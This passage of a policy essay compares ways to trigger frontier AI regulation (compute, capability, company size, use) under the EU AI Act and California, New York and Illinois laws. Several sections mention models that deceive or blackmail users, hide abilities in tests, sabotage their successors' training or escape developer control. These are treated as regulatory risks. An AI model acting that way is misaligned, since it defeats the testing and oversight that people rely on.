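The ranges also contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning regard this as considerable evidence for the method, but it seems a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The share of AI computation used for training is also uncertain. They start from an estimate of 40% for 2024 but mention another of 90%. The database includes only models that are, for example, highly cited, expensive or widely used, so the medians are probably too low. However, they may overstate the EU's workload, because they include models that developers will never offer in Europe. Still, even the bottom of the range for 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028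 is more than three times the count in April 2025. To examine every such model closely, a regulator would need many more staff or a higher threshold.

The alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest current model. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this rule stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Judging by the medians, a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover about 48 new models in 2028 alone.

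A relative line would give the regulator a steady workload, but it would rise whenever a company trained a bigger model. Suppose the rule covers new models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. If that run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the line is 5 × 10²⁵. A company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the line rises to 5 × 10²⁶. A developer that releases a model of 10²⁶ FLOP the following month is exempt, although its model can do just as much harm as it could have done a month earlier. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative line depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. A fixed line makes more sense if the worry is that a model could help somebody make a known pathogen. A relative line is better suited to unfamiliar abilities, which will probably appear first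 in the largest models.

EU law has elements of both. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stays fixed until the European Commission changes it, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise, so a model that only just exceeds the threshold should become easier to exempt each year. However, the developer has to argue the case for each such model separately with the Commission.

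### Computation outside the training run

Training thresholds work best if most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this might be changing. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs and were making progress with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, which adds to inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model.

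Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. The objection to covering systems by training compute holds even if it has not. Two copies of a model have the same training compute, but one may solve problems that the other cannot because its user lets it work for longer.

Training-compute thresholds can cover reinforcement learning more easily than inference after release. Caputo read the AI Act as counting only pretraining, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count any computation that directly contributes to changes in a model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning. Inference after release normally does not change the parameters, so even a very broad definition of training will not include it.

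Inference can use a lot of compute. A model with 10¹¹ parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. If a user has the model reason for 50,000 tokens, repeats this 100 times and keeps the best result, the question takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times as much. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, a model could match much larger ones while staying well below the European threshold.

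Ansari also finds that no duty attaches to inference in the AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 or a British code of practice without statutory force. Only the AI Act is a law in force, and the survey omits American state laws, so it is weak evidence about regulation worldwide. The gap in the AI Act is also narrower than this finding suggests, because once a model is in the systemic-risk group, its developer must manage its risks throughout its life, including while people use it. The Act deals poorly with a model that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP in training but becomes dangerous when somebody runs it for a long time.

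One remedy Caputo discusses is to count all the computation used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would watch for customers whose use of a model exceeded the compute used to train it, and would report those customers to regulators unless they were trusted or had permission. But high total use may only mean that a model is popular. If the model in the worked example handled 10¹³ tokens a day for ordinary customers, its use would exceed its training compute within a week. Counting by customer or by task would avoid this, but cloud companies would then have to find out what their customers were doing. Caputo concedes that such a system would be more intrusive than one that only looks for large training runs. It might also fail, because some dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of computation.

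The technology for supervising inference is more developed than the law. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. However, the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that users have low to medium skill. They also apply to models that large commercial providers host, and such controls are much less effective when people run a model on their own hardware.

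### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen. Ansari also considers it useful as a screen, but not sufficient.

This answer works well when the filter catches too much, but less well when it catches too little. If a harmless video generator crosses the line, its developer has to write a notification, make its case and meet the extra duties until the Commission decides. A model that never reaches the line may never be examined closely, because the Commission can designate it only if somebody notices it first. Caputo expects the 10²⁵ line to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since the EU's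 AI Office has limited resources and the line gives it a definite cut-off.

The strength of the reply also depends on what happens to models above the threshold. Under the AI Act, they receive more scrutiny, and their developers can contest the classification. The reply is much less convincing for the pause in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, where crossing the same threshold would generally be enough to stop the work.

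### Testing for the danger itself

A law could instead apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on laboratory tests. A capability trigger fits the law's purpose far more closely than a training compute threshold. It would cover a small model trained for cyberattacks and leave out a very large one that could only make videos.

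A capability threshold could also take account of inference, provided that testers run the model as long and as often as a determined attacker would. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 3% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. A law covering models that succeed in half of all tests would therefore have to state how many attempts make up a test. Otherwise, the same model could be exempt or covered depending on the number of attempts.

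The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows whether the law applies until the developer has built the model and somebody has tested it. By then it is too late for some duties, such as following rules about training data or protecting the half-finished model from theft. Bommasani and colleagues also consider it unsettled which evaluations are trustworthy enough for legal use. They warn against letting developers alone decide whether a law covers them, citing research on an earlier New York AI policy that suggests many will do nothing.

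A capability trigger may give developers a reason not to test their models. Suppose a test costs $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that the result will bring the model under duties that cost $50 million. The expected cost of running the test is $11 million, while skipping it costs nothing if the law applies only to abilities that somebody has demonstrated. In general, the expected cost of testing is *t* + *pK*, where *t* is the price of the test, *p* the chance of a positive result and *K* the cost of the duties, so the incentive to avoid testing is greatest for the models most likely to be dangerous. A developer could also run a weak test that was unlikely to reveal the ability.

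Developers have other reasons to test. They want to know what they are selling, and a company that chose not to test may have trouble defending itself if victims sue. But a legislature that relied on those reasons would be trusting companies to voluntarily run tests that could bring them under regulation.

It could reword the law to cover every model that has the ability, whether or not anybody has demonstrated it. The AI Act already does this on paper, since it classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities, at any level of compute. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to notify depends only on compute until the Commission adds other benchmarks. A developer below the compute threshold could therefore have the extra duties without having to tell anybody, and perhaps without knowing it.

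A more promising approach is to make the test compulsory and use compute to decide who has to take it. The European presumption has a similar effect above 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer that offers no evidence about its model stays in the systemic-risk group. If a $1 million test has an 80% chance of freeing that developer from duties that would cost $50 million, it can expect to gain $39 million by testing. Developers below the threshold still have an incentive to avoid testing. To cover smaller models, a legislature would have to lower the threshold, and many more developers would then have to test models that turn out to be harmless.

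## Covering developers, deployers or users

Suppose a laboratory trains a model and publishes its weights, the parameters needed to run it. A second company fine-tunes the model on medical records. A hospital builds the result into a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a nurse follows its advice. A legislature concerned that the tool might rank a dying child as a minor case could place a duty on the developer, on the company that modified the model, on the hospital as deployer or on the nurse as user. The choice of who bears a duty is separate from the choice of what triggers it. A statute can be triggered by a model's training compute and still put duties on a whole company.

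Curl and Rozenshtein suggest giving responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the second company trained only on adult patients and concealed this, that company is the obvious candidate. If it gave a clear warning and the hospital used the tool on children anyway, the obvious candidate is the hospital. The laboratory may never have heard of the hospital and could have done little in either case. But if the original model had developed a tendency in training to deceive its users, the nurse would almost certainly not notice, and only the laboratory would be well placed to look for the problem.

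### The case for covering large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large AI companies as organisations. Entity-based regulation covers a company because of a characteristic such as its yearly research spending, and the company's legal duties can extend to all its risky activities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with an earlier approach that failed, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An amendment added that the training compute must cost at least $100 million, so that the bill would not cover more and more ordinary models as computation got cheaper. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. In the same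 month as the veto, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

Even a perfect measure of each model would miss the risks that come from the company developing it. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to build models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. Combinations of models can also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that is a highly capable autonomous agent but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model trained on secret data about biological threats. Each model might raise little concern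 when tested alone, but the two together could do serious harm.

Companies also change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and legislators can track which firms spend the most even if they cannot follow new training methods. An entity-based law also avoids some disputes about what counts as a new model, such as whether a fine-tuned version needs its own report under a law that requires one for every new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems they are training, storing or running, and to disclose especially risky decisions between reports.

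Their illustrative trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means training models on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. This repeats the vague language of AGI definitions, but the vagueness causes fewer problems here because a company that spends $1 billion on chatbots can hardly deny that it wants them to do many things. A carmaker that spends the same amount on self-driving software is a harder case, because the software has to cope with unfamiliar situations but performs only one kind of task. The carmaker probably falls outside the definition.

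The proposal rests partly on a comparison between banks and drugs. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise many financial institutions as companies. A developer that runs its models on its own servers resembles a bank, since it can change the model, the filters or the monitoring on any day. The comparison is much weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, because copies of the model leave the developer's control, as pills do, and customers can alter and copy them.

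Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no measurements of how much more slowly companies change, and a fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated. A company that doubles its research budget every year goes from $250 million to $1 billion in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature would sometimes have to adjust the threshold, but it could do so using company accounts, without deciding what counts as training.

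### Texas HB 1709 and the case against regulating uses

Use-based regulation attaches duties to what people do with AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Its basic framework appeared in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and education.

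The trouble came from the bill's broad definition of "decision", which included small choices on the way to a final one. An employer that advertises a job on a social network relies on the network's algorithm to choose who sees the ad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the employer would plausibly have needed an impact assessment for posting the ad, and conceivably another for using a chatbot to draft the job description. (Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but the argument applies equally to a larger one.) The paperwork would also have involved technical questions that AI researchers might struggle to answer. Some firms would have avoided AI altogether, while others would have left every decision about it to senior management, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect would slow the experiments businesses use to discover what a new technology is good for.

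This is good evidence against HB 1709 but weaker evidence against use-based law, since much of the burden came from one definition. A bill limited to final hiring decisions would not have covered the social media advertisement. HB 1709 was also a form of civil rights law and was not meant to prevent catastrophes. A statute about AI in power stations would affect far fewer businesses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more general objection that better drafting cannot remove. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive, its users can neither detect the tendency reliably nor correct it. They may also be the first people the model harms, so it would make little sense to give them a legal duty to stop it from, for example, blackmailing them.

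### The best case for regulating uses

For many other harms, the people who use a model know more than its developer. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a medical diagnosis tool and check the tool against real cases. Nobody can set a comparable error rate for a general-purpose model, because an error that is harmless in a poem may be fatal in a prescription. Agencies that oversee medicines, road vehicles and employment already have inspectors and testing procedures, and many can regulate AI products without a new statute.

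Use-based rules can also treat vaccine research and weapons work differently, even when both rely on the same model. Because they regulate the activity, they apply no matter who trained the model, where, or how cheaply, unlike rules triggered by a developer's size. A hospital has to meet the same error limit whether its model comes from OpenAI, a start-up or an anonymous download.

Use-based law works best when the user is identifiable and has something to lose. Curl and Rozenshtein note that malicious users can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers, and that penalties for individual misuse come only after the harm. It can also be unclear which agency is responsible for a product, as when one chatbot gives medical advice and answers insurance questions. Use-based law is therefore well suited to regulating loan decisions or diagnostic tools, but poorly suited to preventing a model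 from escaping its developer's control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to focus on developers, but they accept that rules about models and uses also have a role. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which risks are serious enough to legislate on first.

### Cheap models, open weights and divided companies

The most serious objection to an entity-based trigger is that a small company might build something dangerous. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, which a start-up with $50 million could afford. If the cost fell by 90% each year, the start-up could afford it after about 16 months. Both rates are assumptions, but any steady fall eventually brings the cost below the threshold.

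Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and concede that they have no very good answer. They say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a law for large developers would still be necessary but not enough, because new risks would keep appearing at the frontier. Adding strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

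An entity-based law could still give the government early warning of dangerous abilities. If a covered company reports that its new model can design a pathogen, the government can strengthen laboratories and hospitals in the months or years before smaller firms catch up. This works only if a covered company develops the ability first. A start-up that discovers a better training method could do so before anyone has reported it.

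Open weights raise a different problem, because the developer may be large and fully covered. A law can require it to test the model before publication, including after deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the copies or monitor how people use them. Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that it is fair to blame a developer for every failure among hundreds of applications built on its model. A legislature could instead put duties on whoever modifies the model, but most modifiers are small and there may be thousands of them. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a modifier the duties of a model's provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts ordinary fine-tuning, but it can also exempt the removal of a model's safeguards, which can take far less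 compute.

A large company might also try to avoid the law by dividing its spending. Four subsidiaries that each spend $300 million would all fall below the $1 billion threshold, though together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with this in company, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that such splits would be conspicuous in an industry with so few frontier firms. Their sample wording doesn't combine affiliates' spending, but a drafter could easily fix that. Independent partners are harder to cover. If one company pretrains a model for $600 million and a separately owned company spends $600 million on reinforcement learning, neither reaches the threshold. Spending can also be hard to value, for example when a cloud company invests in a laboratory by giving it computing time.

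One response is to combine compute and spending tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. This protects small firms from duties they could not afford, but the developer of a cheap, dangerous model is exempt if it falls below either threshold.

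### The coverage tests in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws also combine a fact about the model with a fact about the company, and their definitions are nearly identical. They appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The test has three steps:

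1. The model must be a foundation model, with broad training data, a design meant for general output and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks.
2. If its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it is a frontier model, and whoever trained it or has begun training it is a frontier developer.
3. If the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

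Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing severe risks. In New York and Illinois, the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation also apply only to large developers.

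The revenue test gives different results from a spending test. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and spends it all on research, but has sold nothing, is not a large frontier developer in any of the three states. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it, and so would ARI's if the laboratory had trained a model large enough to meet ARI's compute test. The revenue test also works with a delay, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 becomes "large" only in January 2029, however powerful its models were in the meantime. But revenue is a familiar figure, and the test exempts the firms that could least afford to comply.

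| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits only from 1 January 2028 |
| **Territorial wording** | None in the definitions | Covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois |
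| **Review of the law's scope** | Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions yearly, starting by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 includes any recommended changes to the act | Yearly report from 2029 includes any recommended changes to the act |

California's review has the most specific instructions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature also found that models the law leaves out, from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to pass further legislation.

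New York adopted this wording when it rewrote the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the rewrite brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The rewrite dropped a clause about distillation, which the National Law Review describes. The clause would have covered a company with enough revenue that used a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, even if the smaller one took far less computation. Without it, the act lacks a partial answer to the problem of capable models that take little computation to train. The rewritten act also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

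Whether these laws cover a company that modifies somebody else's model depends on the difference between a frontier model and a frontier developer. The compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model may well be a frontier model too. But in California and New York, a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. A firm that adds a small amount of fine-tuning is therefore outside both laws. The Illinois definition doesn't mention what the person has used, and refers only to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold. A court would probably still exclude such a firm, but the Illinois wording leaves more room for argument.

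Models that a developer uses only internally are partly covered. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a release report. A large developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also regularly send summaries of any assessments of those catastrophic risks to the state. These duties address some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worries, but they concern frontier models, so they wouldn't cover two smaller models that are dangerous in combination, or a stolen algorithm. ARI would go further by counting internal use as deployment, arguing that models can reach dangerous capabilities inside a company before the public has access to them.

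The laws can affect companies far outside the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in these states and across the country. New York's wording can plausibly extend to a developer in Paris or Shenzhen, because a developer that lets a customer in Buffalo use its model has made the model available to a third party there, wherever the servers are. Publishing the weights for anyone to copy also fits the definition of deployment. The revenue test isn't limited to sales in the state or even in the United States.

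### Four cases

The differences between the triggers are easiest to see in four invented cases:

- A laboratory spends $3 billion a year on AI research, most of it on training, and has $2 billion in revenue. It has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only internally, to write research code.
- A start-up has spent $50 million in total and has no revenue. With 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has trained a model that finds software flaws as well as the laboratory's does.
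- A firm with $30 million in revenue takes an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and fine-tunes it with 10²² FLOP to choose among job applicants.
- A foreign developer has the same budget and revenue as the laboratory. It has no American office but sells access to a model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to customers in all three states.

The table shows whether each trigger would cover the company, assuming that the law extends to developers abroad.

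| Trigger | Laboratory | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Only if the original training run counts against the firm | Yes |
| Model has shown a dangerous capability in tests | Yes, if somebody tests it | Yes, if somebody tests it | Yes, if the fine-tuned model has the ability and somebody tests it | Yes, if somebody tests it |
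| More than $1 billion a year on covered research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The three state laws | Yes, as a large developer, but with no release report | No | No in California and New York, probably not in Illinois | Yes, as a large developer |
| Use of AI in decisions about jobs or credit | No | Not until a business uses the model for one | Yes | Its local business customers, and the developer too if the law names developers |

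Only the capability trigger can cover both the laboratory and the start-up, provided that somebody runs the tests. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover both without a test, but it would also cover many harmless models. A legislature that chose an entity-based law would need another way to learn about the start-up. It could offer free government testing to small developers, or require cloud companies to report unusual training runs below the normal threshold.

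Use-based law most clearly succeeds with the fine-tuning firm. The firm's product could reject qualified applicants because of their race, and the developer of the original model would have had no reason to test for that. But if the firm had fine-tuned the same model to write malware, a law about jobs and credit would not apply, and perhaps only criminal law would.

The table's "yes" for the foreign developer does not guarantee enforcement. A state attorney general can sue, but will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The threat of losing access to American customers may persuade a company that earns money from them, but it has much less force against one that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the country. Local deployers would then be the easiest to regulate, because a hospital or bank that runs the downloaded model is in the country and could lose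 its licence.

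## Obligations that rise with risk

Few legislators want to regulate the developer of a spelling checker as strictly as one whose model can design a pathogen. Risk-based regulation therefore imposes heavier duties on riskier activities. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the term can also mean regulation that officials develop with tools such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Such regulation doesn't need tiers of duties, since a cost-benefit analysis might support the same speed limit for every vehicle.

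The usual measure of risk is probability times severity:

*R* = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability of the harm and *H* its size. A 1% chance of a $50 million accident gives a risk of $500,000. So does a one-in-a-million chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The formula ranks the two equally, although a company can insure against the accident and nobody could pay for the catastrophe. For this reason a legislature may want to give severity extra weight.

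### From intended uses to a tier for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, describe the tiers in the European Commission's proposal:

- Prohibited practices, such as unjustified social scoring by public authorities.
- High-risk systems, which are either safety components of products such as medical devices or systems intended for areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Their developers have to manage risks throughout the system's life and show that it meets the requirements before selling it.
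- All other systems, for which there are voluntary codes of conduct and ordinary product safety law.

This works only for products with a definite purpose, which general-purpose models lack. After the success of ChatGPT, the EU's other lawmaking bodies proposed two ways to fit these models in. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use to meet the high-risk requirements, unless its developer had in good faith excluded all such uses in the instructions. Almost any chatbot could have ended up in the high-risk tier, or avoided it because of a paragraph in its instructions. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for developers of foundation models, who would have to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not reduce.

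The final Act, with its stricter tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk, is closer to Parliament's idea. The definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model. The definition does not mention intended use. The use-based tiers still apply alongside it, so a hospital's triage tool can be a high-risk system built on a model with systemic risk.

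Kretschmer and colleagues criticise the whole approach for extending product safety law to a technology it does not suit. Product safety law starts with a particular harm and requires measures that make it less likely, but a versatile model can cause too many kinds of harm for this to work. They also doubt some of the duties, including human oversight of high-risk systems, because people can check only a sample of a busy system's output. If a system makes a disastrous error once in 100,000 outputs and a reviewer reads 1,000 of them, the reviewer has about a 1% chance of seeing one. The duties may therefore achieve little even if a law puts a system in the right tier.

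### Whether the formula fits AGI

A more basic objection is that AGI does not fit any notion of risk that regulators now use. The argument can take this form:

1. A law can match duties to risk only if somebody can estimate the probability and the severity of the harm.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster caused by AGI, because there is no record of such systems to learn from.
3. The severity has no upper limit.
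4. An AGI would be an agent. It would choose its own steps towards a goal and might react to safeguards, so its risk would not hold still while an inspector measured it.
5. Therefore a law cannot match duties to the risk of AGI.

The claim about probability is largely right for loss of control, which is also why a court could hardly apply a ban on any system that "could" cause extinction. Misuse is easier to study because researchers can compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. Besides, a tiered law only requires regulators to rank models by risk. If two models differ only in that one can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, that one is riskier, whatever the exact chance of an attack. Ranking is much harder when the dangers differ in kind, such as when one model is good at hacking and another tends to deceive its users.

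Harm to people now alive is limited to roughly eight billion deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome amounts to 8 expected deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance to 8 million, which a legislature could easily put in different tiers. The formula fails only if someone treats the loss as infinite, perhaps because extinction would also prevent an endless number of future lives. Any chance above zero then gives the same infinite risk, so a spelling checker would be in the same tier as a superintelligence. If the loss is finite, a huge *H* mainly makes errors in *p* more serious, so the problem is still the missing probabilities.

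The claim about agency is the most troublesome. Unlike a bridge, a capable system might behave well in a test and differently afterwards. At least one developer, Anthropic, already plans for something like this. In February 2026 it added "high-stakes sabotage" to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written plan for catastrophic risks. The category covers models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and manipulate how their successors are trained or deployed, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But regulators have long dealt with agents that react to rules. A bank limits what any one trader can do because it cannot be sure of every trader's intentions, and a supervisor can require such limits without estimating how likely any particular trader is to be dishonest. A law could similarly limit a model's access to money, to its own weights or to the training of other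 models.

So the conclusion is too strong. The formula cannot produce precise tiers for AGI, but a law can still impose heavier duties on more dangerous systems by using other evidence of danger.

### Attaching duties to tested capabilities

One option is to base obligations on what a model can do in tests. Anthropic (2026) describes the original September 2023 version of its safety policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. A statute could have the same structure, and nobody would have to calculate the probability of an attack for each model.

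Whoever chooses the thresholds must still judge that some abilities make a disaster likely enough to justify a safeguard. But a legislature or an agency makes this rough judgment once and can revise it later, which is much more manageable than making a separate estimate for every release.

In practice, it can be hard to determine how much risk a model poses, a problem Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Once its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

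A law therefore has to assign the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. It could require safeguards only once somebody has shown that a model has the dangerous ability, or it could require them until the developer has shown that the model lacks it. Anthropic reports that it took the second approach and applied the safeguards while still uncertain. As a legal rule, this would burden some harmless models whose developers could not prove that they lack the ability, but like the European compute presumption, it would give developers a reason to test. Neither rule is reliable if a model can conceal its abilities, so the point about agency still applies. Limits on access help here because they do not depend on accurate test results.

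### The range of duties

The table lists six duties and shows how far Europe and California impose them. The duties run only roughly from lightest to heaviest, since strong security can cost far more than a modest safety requirement. The European column covers the AI Act's general rules, the code of practice and Article 55 of the Act, which contains the main extra duties for models with systemic risk.

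| Duty | What it is meant to achieve | EU | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lets officials and the public learn what the developer knows | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content, for all general-purpose models | Public report on each new frontier model |
| Published safety framework | Makes the developer plan ahead and lets others compare its conduct with the plan | Through the code of practice | Large developers must write, publish and follow one |
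| Testing before release | Finds dangerous abilities before outsiders can use them | Evaluation with state-of-the-art methods | The framework explains how the developer assesses risks |
| Security of model weights | Keeps thieves from running the model without its safeguards | "Adequate" cybersecurity | The framework explains how the developer protects them |
| Limits on internal use | Prevents theft, accidents or sabotage before release | No fixed limits, and partial coverage of internal models | The framework covers the risks, but the law sets no limits |
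| Required level of safety | Makes the developer achieve a result as well as follow a procedure | Duty to mitigate systemic risks, with no stated level | None |

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Developers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists duties to ensure adequate cybersecurity and handle serious incidents.

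Much depends on what counts as "adequate" or "state of the art". Williams and Freund note that the code of practice's chapter on safety and security makes the Act's provisions more concrete. Signing the code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must still show the European Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

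Internal use is a harder case. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act can treat a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system for the developer's own use. Certain purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. But the Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A laboratory that runs its payroll with an unreleased frontier model therefore seems to be covered. If it uses the same model to design the next one, it can argue that this is exempt research, even though a model with that job has the best opportunity to sabotage its successor.

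SB 53 imposes relatively light obligations. Large developers must update their frameworks every year, according to ZwillGen (2025), but the statute leaves most of the content to them. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and it found that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. This is the idea of risk-based regulation, but it appears in the statute's findings rather than its duties.

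ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This fairly describes SB 53, but it is too sweeping if ARI meant to include Europe, where developers must mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can judge whether their methods are adequate. Still, Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain.

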